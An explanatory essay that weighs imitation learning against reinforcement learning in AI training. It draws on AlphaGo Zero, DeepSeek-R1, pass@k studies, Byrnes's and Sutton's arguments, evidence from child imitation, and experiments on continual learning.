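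AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, was given the rules of Go but no human games, and began by playing at random. After three days of training, it beat the program that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. That result exaggerates the benefit of going without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and search method. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had the same kind of network and search, though it had started from human games and used some hand-designed features. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. The team also trained a network of the same design only to copy human players. It predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

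In Go, starting by copying human games was unnecessary, and it may even have been a handicap. But Go is unusual because a program playing against itself always produces successes to learn from. One side wins every game, even if both play at random. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner. When a network writes random text about a maths problem, all its attempts fail, so it has no successes to learn from.

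Despite the "Zero" in its name, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, began with a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, mostly written by people. DeepSeek then trained it by reinforcement learning, skipping only the supervised fine-tuning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model solved 15.6 per cent of problems at the first attempt before reinforcement learning and 77.9 per cent afterwards, according to the version of the paper in *Nature*. The pretrained model therefore already solved enough problems to learn from its correct answers.

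R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek trained the companion model, R1, by first fine-tuning the pretrained model on a few thousand readable solutions, then alternating reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, hardly more than R1-Zero, but it was easier to read and better at general tasks such as writing. Comparing the two models shows what a little extra copying adds to a model that has already copied an enormous amount, whereas comparing the two Go programs showed what happens without any copying.

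DeepSeek's team also compared practice with copying in a much smaller model. The model solved 47.0 per cent of the competition problems when trained by reinforcement learning, but 72.6 per cent when trained instead to reproduce R1's solutions. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and it is imitation learning with a machine as the demonstrator.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025) went further than DeepSeek by using no human-written practice problems. Their system, Absolute Zero, generated its own programming problems and ran code to check the answers. On average it did slightly better at maths and programming than similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But it too started from a pretrained model, and there seems to be no comparable result for a language model that has never been trained on human text.

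Outside language, whether an agent needs to start by copying depends on the task and the training method. In 2022 OpenAI trained agents to play the game Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. An agent that started from scratch earned almost no reward, while one that had first copied human players learned to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes skilled players more than 20 minutes. Danijar Hafner and colleagues later trained an agent, Dreamer, to find diamonds without any human examples. Dreamer had simpler controls, and it learned to predict how the game would respond so that it could also practise on its own predictions.

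Agents that learn by practice tend to be specialists. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that DeepMind's early agents for Atari video games usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. The company's superhuman Go player could not have played noughts and crosses. Pretraining on human text gives a model some ability in nearly every subject people write about, which no amount of practice at Go would provide.

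### Whether practice adds new abilities

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Or it may just have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ at each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

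$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers call the average of this over a set of problems pass@k. It can fall while the score for single attempts rises, as in this invented case with two problems:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average for one attempt | 2% | 30% |
| Average for 256 attempts | 99% | 50% |

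Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt or a few, but base models (pretrained models with no further training) overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, the largest base model tested was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, at least as developers then practised it, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but gave them no new ones. Distillation did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

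Some correct answers found in 256 attempts could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. But Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest questions in an easier set. The model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests.

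The loss of variety has a parallel in Go. Although AlphaGo's network played better on its own after practising, the version that had only copied humans worked better as a guide for the program's search. DeepMind's team thought this was because human players choose a wider range of promising moves, while practice had trained the network to favour the single best move.

#### Gains that an average can hide

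A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues checked for this by tracking individual problems. On one set of maths problems, standard training raised their model's score for one attempt from 64.5 to 77.5 per cent and lowered its score for 256 attempts from 96.2 to 93.0 per cent. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

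Chen and colleagues think the losses come from too much practice on problems the model can already solve. Their method mostly leaves out a problem once the model has solved it in a few of eight attempts. On the 2025 AIME, their model then solved 63.3 per cent of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 53.3 per cent for the base model, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three sets, the new method mainly prevented the losses. These results all come from one model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

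Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA (2025) made a stronger claim for reinforcement learning. Using a method they called ProRL, they trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science as well as maths and programming. On some tasks the base model failed however many attempts they gave it, while the trained model succeeded. But their graphs stop at 256 attempts, and a test of that size would almost certainly miss a solution that the base model finds once in 100,000 attempts.

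Liu's and Yue's results can both be right, because a model that can sometimes get each step of a long solution right may still almost never complete it. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps, and the base model has a 10 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will solve the puzzle about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. If practice raises the chance for each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the puzzle 36 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives this explanation for the new abilities that appear during reinforcement learning. Whether the model has learned something new then depends on whether we count steps or whole solutions, and someone who needs the puzzle solved would count whole solutions.

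If this explanation is right, practice should do little for a model that lacks one of the steps. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a test of this on artificial tasks made of small component skills. When the researchers left a third of the skills out of the practice, reinforcement learning did not recover them. Performance recovered when they added worked examples that combined the missing skills with others. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model with the component skills needs very little further training to combine them.

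#### Newer tests

More recent work suggests that Yue's result may not hold for tasks in which a model acts, receives the result and acts again. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on several such tasks, including multi-turn programming and crossing a simulated frozen lake. The trained models continued to outperform the base models as the number of attempts rose.

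The trained models' individual moves were no better, however. When Zhu and colleagues put the base and trained versions of a model in the same situation, the trained one chose the better next step in only 47 per cent of cases in programming and 43 per cent on the lake. But when the researchers inserted a mistake, the trained model chose the better next step about two thirds of the time, and it went on to finish 38.5 per cent of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9 per cent for the base model. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the models had only a few turns, which left little time to recover.

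Good demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so it makes sense that practice would add this skill. But Zhu and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, from a family released in 2025. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that model size matters, reporting that reinforcement learning seemed to build real reasoning ability in smaller models, but that at 32 billion parameters its advantage was mostly in finding solutions with fewer attempts.

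Researchers have also studied models' internal activity, with mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed what a model was likely to write but not how it represented arithmetic mistakes internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning but present by the end.

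Base models from 2026 can do a lot before any of this practice. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested six open base models, and the best fixed 37.7 per cent of a set of real software bugs at the first attempt. Some of that ability may come from copying other models rather than people, since recent pretraining text can include work by models that have already had reinforcement learning. Outside researchers cannot run Yue's test on the strongest commercial models because the companies don't release the base versions.

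### Dividing the credit

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. He accepts that reinforcement learning makes a large practical difference, but says that learning from human text explains far more of how a model can do what it does.

Part of his case is that pretraining supplies far more information than reinforcement learning for the same amount of text. He uses estimates from Ord, who reckons that for most of pretraining a model gets about 3 bits of information from each piece of text (a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers). In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 pieces of text and then learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most 1 bit. The ratio is therefore about 30,000 to 1, and it can exceed a million to 1 for longer tasks.

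Byrnes also uses an invented example. Suppose a random network has a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of completing some task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90 per cent. If every doubling counts as one bit, the two stages contribute

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.001} \approx 10$$

By this count, imitation did 97 per cent of the work.

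The most obvious reply is that some bits matter much more than others. If completing the task is worth £100, the first 322 bits raise the model's expected earnings from nothing to 10p, and the last 10 raise them to £90. Most of the information from pretraining is also useless for any given task. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that a model may store which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while a general method of reasoning might take few bits to describe and improve everything the model does. Ord concedes something similar and adds that his figures are limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn.

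A small amount of information can also produce a large change in the model. The training program uses the score only to select which attempts the model copies. It then makes every word of a successful attempt more likely, much as if the attempt were a new text to copy.

Other readers asked why companies would spend so much on reinforcement learning if it contributes so little. Byrnes roughly estimates that it takes 20 per cent of the computing power used in training, though outsiders don't know the real figure. Heavy spending doesn't contradict him, because companies compare what the next million dollars would buy, and they have already made the easiest gains from pretraining. One reader estimated that ten times as much computing power now removes only about 11 per cent of the remaining avoidable error. A company could therefore sensibly put its next million into reinforcement learning even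 if nearly everything its model knows came from text.

Byrnes also argues that if reinforcement learning had changed models deeply, they would write much stranger reasoning, since a reward for correct answers doesn't require readable English. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers have partly trained models to be readable. Lambert notes that DeepSeek and others penalise models for switching languages as they reason. People can also express original ideas in ordinary words.

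Byrnes's count is a reasonable guide to where a model's knowledge and habits of thought come from, but it is a poor measure of how much worse the model would be without its practice.

#### What finished systems can do

Systems trained both ways now solve problems that are very hard even for specialists. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 of the problems, and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

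The score doesn't show whether reinforcement learning or imitation deserves more credit. Maths answers are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning, but the model learned its mathematics from human papers and textbooks. Even a full set of comparisons would not divide the credit neatly, as the software tasks in Raoof and colleagues show. On those tasks, adding reinforcement learning to demonstrations raised the score by 12.0 points, and adding demonstrations to reinforcement learning raised it by 34.7. These gains add up to 46.7 points, but the model trained with both scored only 35.7. Each kind of training makes the other more useful, so adding the two gains counts part of the improvement twice.

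Developers also combine copying and practice more closely than by doing one after the other. Lambert describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained its model MiMo-V2-Flash. Xiaomi first trained separate specialist models in subjects such as maths, programming and searching for information. A single student model then wrote its own attempts, and the specialists graded them word by word, which gave it far more to learn from than one score at the end. The student matched the best specialist in every subject. It learned partly what the specialists had copied from human text and partly what they had discovered through practice.

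## Whether human learning is evidence about AI training

Developers combine copying and practice because it improves their models' scores, regardless of how children learn. But some researchers draw conclusions about AI training from how people and animals learn, as Sutton did in his conversation with Patel in September 2025.

### Sutton and Patel

Patel suggested that children first learn by imitation and later from experience. Sutton disagreed, saying there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation", only processes for prediction and for trial and error. He also said that supervised learning, in which a learner gets examples of the right output, does not happen in nature. (Imitation learning is supervised learning in which the right output is whatever the demonstrator did.) When Patel asked about school, Sutton called it an exception that should not shape theories of learning.

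Patel answered with Henrich's work on culture. Someone in the Arctic cannot work out alone how to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat safely, so he must start by copying his elders. Sutton accepted this account but called it "a small thing" on top of trial and error and prediction. He thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be close to understanding human intelligence. Patel was more interested in what lets humans, and no other animal, go to the moon or make semiconductors.

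They also disagreed about whether a language model is a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Sutton said that prior knowledge is an early guess at the truth. In his view, a model that has learned only what a person would say has no goal that makes one answer better than another, so it has no truth to guess at.

Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) that imitation gets a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, so that reinforcement learning has something to reward. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but got people from water wheels to solar panels. He accepted that the Go program that started from scratch was better than AlphaGo, but pointed out that AlphaGo was superhuman too, so starting from human games had not been a dead end.

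Patel has the stronger argument on this point for problems whose answers a program can check. The checker supplies the goal, and pretrained models solve enough of the problems to learn from their successes. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions will do.

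Patel also argues that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one word and earns a reward for guessing well. This is half right. Suppose the writer's next word was $a$, and the model gives it the probability $\pi(a)$. If a correct guess earns 1 point and any other guess earns nothing, the expected reward is $\pi(a)$. Reinforcement learning then changes the model in the direction

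$$\nabla \pi(a) = \pi(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the change that raises a quantity fastest. Imitation learning uses $\nabla \log \pi(a)$, without the factor $\pi(a)$ in front. Both push the model the same way, but if it gives the right word a probability of 1 in 1,000, the push from reinforcement learning is on average 1,000 times weaker. The model would need about 1,000 guesses to earn its first point, whereas the text shows it the right word immediately. A baby trying to say a new word is closer to the guesser.

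#### What Sutton said later

In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton gives more credit to learning from others, which he calls "extremely important". He says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that language models are an amazing breakthrough that covers about a quarter of intelligence. Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, does not object to pretraining but complains that models stop learning once people start to use them.

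Sutton seems to have changed his emphasis more than his position. He still says that no animal learns by supervised learning and that school is irrelevant. He had already told Patel in 2025 that starting from human knowledge was not necessarily bad in principle, although it had always turned out badly in practice.

### Testing Sutton's claims

Sutton is mostly right about the first six months of life, the period he asked Patel about. In recordings, babies copy their parents only occasionally, and it is doubtful that newborns imitate at all. But at 14 months many infants can copy a strange action a week after seeing it, so a theory based on the first six months would leave out much of what children soon learn to do.

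Sutton may be right that imitation is not a basic process, but people can depend heavily on an ability they had to learn, as they do on reading. He is wrong to say that psychologists' theories of learning include nothing like imitation, since psychologists have studied it for more than a century.

His claim about supervised learning is strongest for movement. A pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris still has to find out how to move her mouth to say "Paris". Javed adds that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would probably make a different sound. This is the correspondence problem again, and learners have to solve much of it through practice.

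But learners often have a target for the result even when they have none for the muscle movements that produce it. A young zebra finch compares his singing with a song he has memorised. Sutton also accepts that animals learn to predict, and what happens next is the right answer to every prediction. If Ana expects her aunt to say one word and hears another, she can learn from the error much as a language model does, though unlike the model, she doesn't have to say the word herself.

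As with the hand axe, whether culture counts as a small addition depends on whether we measure learning time or the source of the skill. Squirrels and other animals also benefit from copying. Sutton and Patel's remaining disagreement is partly about what they want AI to do. Someone could reasonably ignore most of human culture if they want a robot to climb and jump, but not if they want AI to design a computer chip.

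### How machines imitate differently

Byrnes points out that people can choose whether to copy. If Bob says something odd, Alice might start saying it too, but she might also ask what he means or ignore him. Byrnes thinks she copies him only if she wants to, and that her past rewards shape what she wants. A language model has no such choice in pretraining. If something appears in the training text in a certain context, training makes the model more likely to write it in that context.

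One of his readers objected that people do not always choose what they act out. Under stress, for example, a driver may steer into an obstacle he is staring at.

Byrnes thinks Alice would learn less if she automatically repeated what she heard. She benefits from being able to predict what Bob would say, because she can use the prediction without agreeing with it. Another reader replied that if learning from other people's behaviour makes a learner more capable, it matters little what we call it. A model trained on ordinary people's code gets better at programming in general, not just at repeating what it read.

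The difference is also smaller than it first appears, because a model's predictions depend on context. It can learn that people on a flat-earth forum say the earth is flat, and still give the usual answer in a physics exam. Developers make some of the choices that Alice makes for herself. They decide which texts to leave out, and later training affects which kinds of writer the model resembles. So the model copies selectively in a sense, though its developers do much of the selecting.

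Language models do not face the correspondence problem that children do, so the absence of supervised learning in nature is weaker evidence against using it to train models. Animals may do without supervised learning because nobody can give them the right muscle commands, rather than because it wouldn't work. Patel compares people and models to birds and planes, which both fly but in different ways.

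Humans and language models also learn from very different amounts of data. Patel says that language models usually train on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. If four tokens make about three words, someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 84,000 years to get through DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens. A child hears far less language, but she can also see, touch and test the things that people talk about. Even if copying is a poor way to learn from what one child sees in a year, it could still be a good way to learn from a large share of everything people have written.

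#### Passing on knowledge and discovering it

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) contrast children with language models, which they describe as "efficient and powerful imitation engines" and as cultural technologies that help people pass on what they already know. They treat discovering something new as a separate ability, and tested it by asking children and models to find new tools and work out unfamiliar causes.

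In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass. People usually keep a ruler with a compass, but a teapot is more useful because its round base can be traced. Children chose useful objects like the teapot more often than the models did. The models were from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The contrast between learning from others and finding things out is still useful, even if children imitate often. A child can get most of her knowledge from other people and still be good at finding things out, while a model can be excellent at learning from people and poor at discovery. But the boundary is blurred, because a model that combines what different people know may produce an answer that none of them had. Reinforcement learning can also discover things that no text contains, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

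### Whether a system can copy the ability to keep learning

A person who learns a new subject changes in a way that most language models do not. When a chatbot recalls someone's name, it usually looks the name up in stored text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that the chatbot's weights, or parameters, stay the same. In continual learning, experience changes the weights.

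Byrnes argued in March 2026 that a system cannot acquire this ability by imitation:

1. Take a program that learns a video game from scratch by changing its weights over a million steps.
2. Train a language-model-style network to predict every move the program makes along the way, from its first clumsy attempts to its best play.
3. Freeze the network's weights and let it play on.

Byrnes expects the network to reproduce the kinds of play in its training data, but not to keep improving over the next 10 million moves, as the original program might. With its weights fixed, it would have to simulate the original program's learning using only its temporary internal activity. A real network can only find the closest match among the computations it can perform each time it chooses a move, whereas an imaginary computer with unlimited power could search all possible programs and find the learning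 program itself.

If engineers instead ran the learning program and let it change its weights, the system would keep improving, but Byrnes would no longer call this imitation learning.

#### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes illustrates the problem with linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose developers removed all of it from a model's training text, then gave the trained model several linear algebra textbooks without changing its weights. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

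Byrnes's reason is that the concepts depend on one another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand what a matrix is and then how matrix multiplication works. A language model passes the text through a fixed number of layers each time it chooses a word, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. Byrnes thinks these layers are too few to build up the whole subject, and the model has to start again with the next word. A human student would need weeks too, but she would return to the book each day with a brain that the previous day's study had changed.

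Several readers replied that the model could write notes. The words it has written feed back into its first layer, so it can build on conclusions it reached in its last layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words could in principle take a million steps in sequence. If it wrote a good explanation of matrices, it could start from that explanation when it reached eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write notes that suit the way it reads.

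Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook material. The books already contain good explanations, and the model still has to make sense of everything again for each word it writes. For the same reason, he thinks a student would gain little if she could send her notes back in time to herself before the course.

Neither side has shown that it is right. The limited number of layers restricts what a model can work out before it writes one word, but this does not establish how good its notes could become. The opposite argument shows that enough steps are available, but not that a model would learn to use them well. As Byrnes says, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. His indirect evidence includes the billions of dollars companies spend each year on pretraining data, but they might spend as much even if notes worked moderately well.

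The video game version would be easier to test. Researchers could stop recording the learning program well before it reached its best play, train a network on that record, and see whether the network went on to beat every score in the record. Some researchers have published experiments in which they claim networks learned how to learn this way. Byrnes is sceptical, because a network that was trained on the program's later, better play could have copied its strategies. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent, and then wins on their own second try, has learned how to beat that opponent but hasn't necessarily become a faster learner.

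One reader reported training a network to imitate an algorithm that gradually finds out which of several options gives the highest reward. The training runs lasted only 50 steps, but the network kept learning up to the 100th. This suggests that a network can copy a simple way of learning, at least for a little longer than the runs it was trained on. The experiment hardly tests whether a network could copy the way a person learns mathematics.

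#### Experiments on continual learning

Some people at AI companies expect continual learning to be easier than all this suggests. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence for this, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Some of them improve the model's written instructions or notes, and others change its weights. In one test, the model had to learn first to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then to answer questions about biology. A method that rewrote the instructions improved the finance results by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain was lost when the model moved on to biology. Only one method finished with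 all three scores at or above their starting levels. It changed the weights while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers.

The same method did badly when the facts changed. In a test based on monthly versions of Wikipedia, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Rewriting the instructions taught the model the most new facts, but also somewhat worsened its performance on old ones. Reinforcement learning combined new and old facts better, but it failed at predicting share prices, where the rewards were too unreliable.

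Written notes helped agents that carried out a chain of instructions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A playbook drawn from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 0 to 40 per cent after copying a stronger agent's successful attempts. On ten-step chains, all the agents still failed nearly every time.

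These results show that notes can improve a model's work on a familiar kind of task, and that changing the weights often preserves new skills better. But no task required the model to build up a new subject from its foundations. The main tests also switched off the model's extended reasoning, which Byrnes's critics are counting on.

A model can learn when to take notes by copying examples, but it seems to need practice to do it well. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained agents to condense long material into notes as they worked. Copying examples made an agent take notes more than four times as often but hardly changed its accuracy. Reinforcement learning then removed the unnecessary notes and made the useful ones more reliable. The combination beat copying alone by 23.9 percentage points and reinforcement learning alone by 8.8. Without the examples, the agent rarely took good notes by chance, so reinforcement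 learning taught it to avoid taking notes.

Sutton and Javed want a network's weights to keep changing, but a network that adjusts to one new example tends to damage what it has already learned. Sutton thinks this can be fixed if each weight learns at its own speed, so that most barely move, and if the network keeps adding new random units. He and Javed hope to make this work well in the next couple of years. Their success would not show that imitation is a bad way to begin, because a system could copy first and keep learning afterwards.

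### Arguing from people to machines

Even if people rarely imitate, imitation might still make an AI system competent. People may imitate little even where imitation would work. Babies cannot see the muscle commands they would have to copy, and adults in many experiments would earn more if they copied more. Machines may not face the same obstacles. Hardly anyone learns to cook by reading 10,000 recipe books, but this is little evidence about what an AI system could learn by reading them all in an afternoon.

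Even if people imitate a great deal, this would show that imitation can make an AI system competent only if copying gave people their competence without much help from practice. The evidence is mostly against this. A finch that has memorised a song still needs weeks of singing, and a beginner who has watched a toolmaker still hits the stone in the wrong place.

A machine might need less practice than a person, however, because it can copy the results of other people's practice. The chess models learned from the moves of experienced players, and they had no muscles to train. But a record of skilled performance may show little about how to recover from the copier's own mistakes. Whether imitation is enough also depends on the task. It might be enough for answering exam questions but not for running a laboratory for ten years, especially if Byrnes is right about continual learning.

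Human learning is better evidence about what is possible. People become competent with far less text than a language model is trained on, so a learner does not need trillions of words. People can also relearn basic skills as adults. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. So a machine that keeps learning in this way must be possible in principle, unless brains can do something machines cannot.

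A machine need not acquire abilities the way humans and other animals do. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls animal learning a source of inspiration and not a constraint. If so, he needs evidence from AI itself to show that imitation is the wrong starting point. AlphaGo Zero is such evidence for Go, but he has nothing comparable for language.
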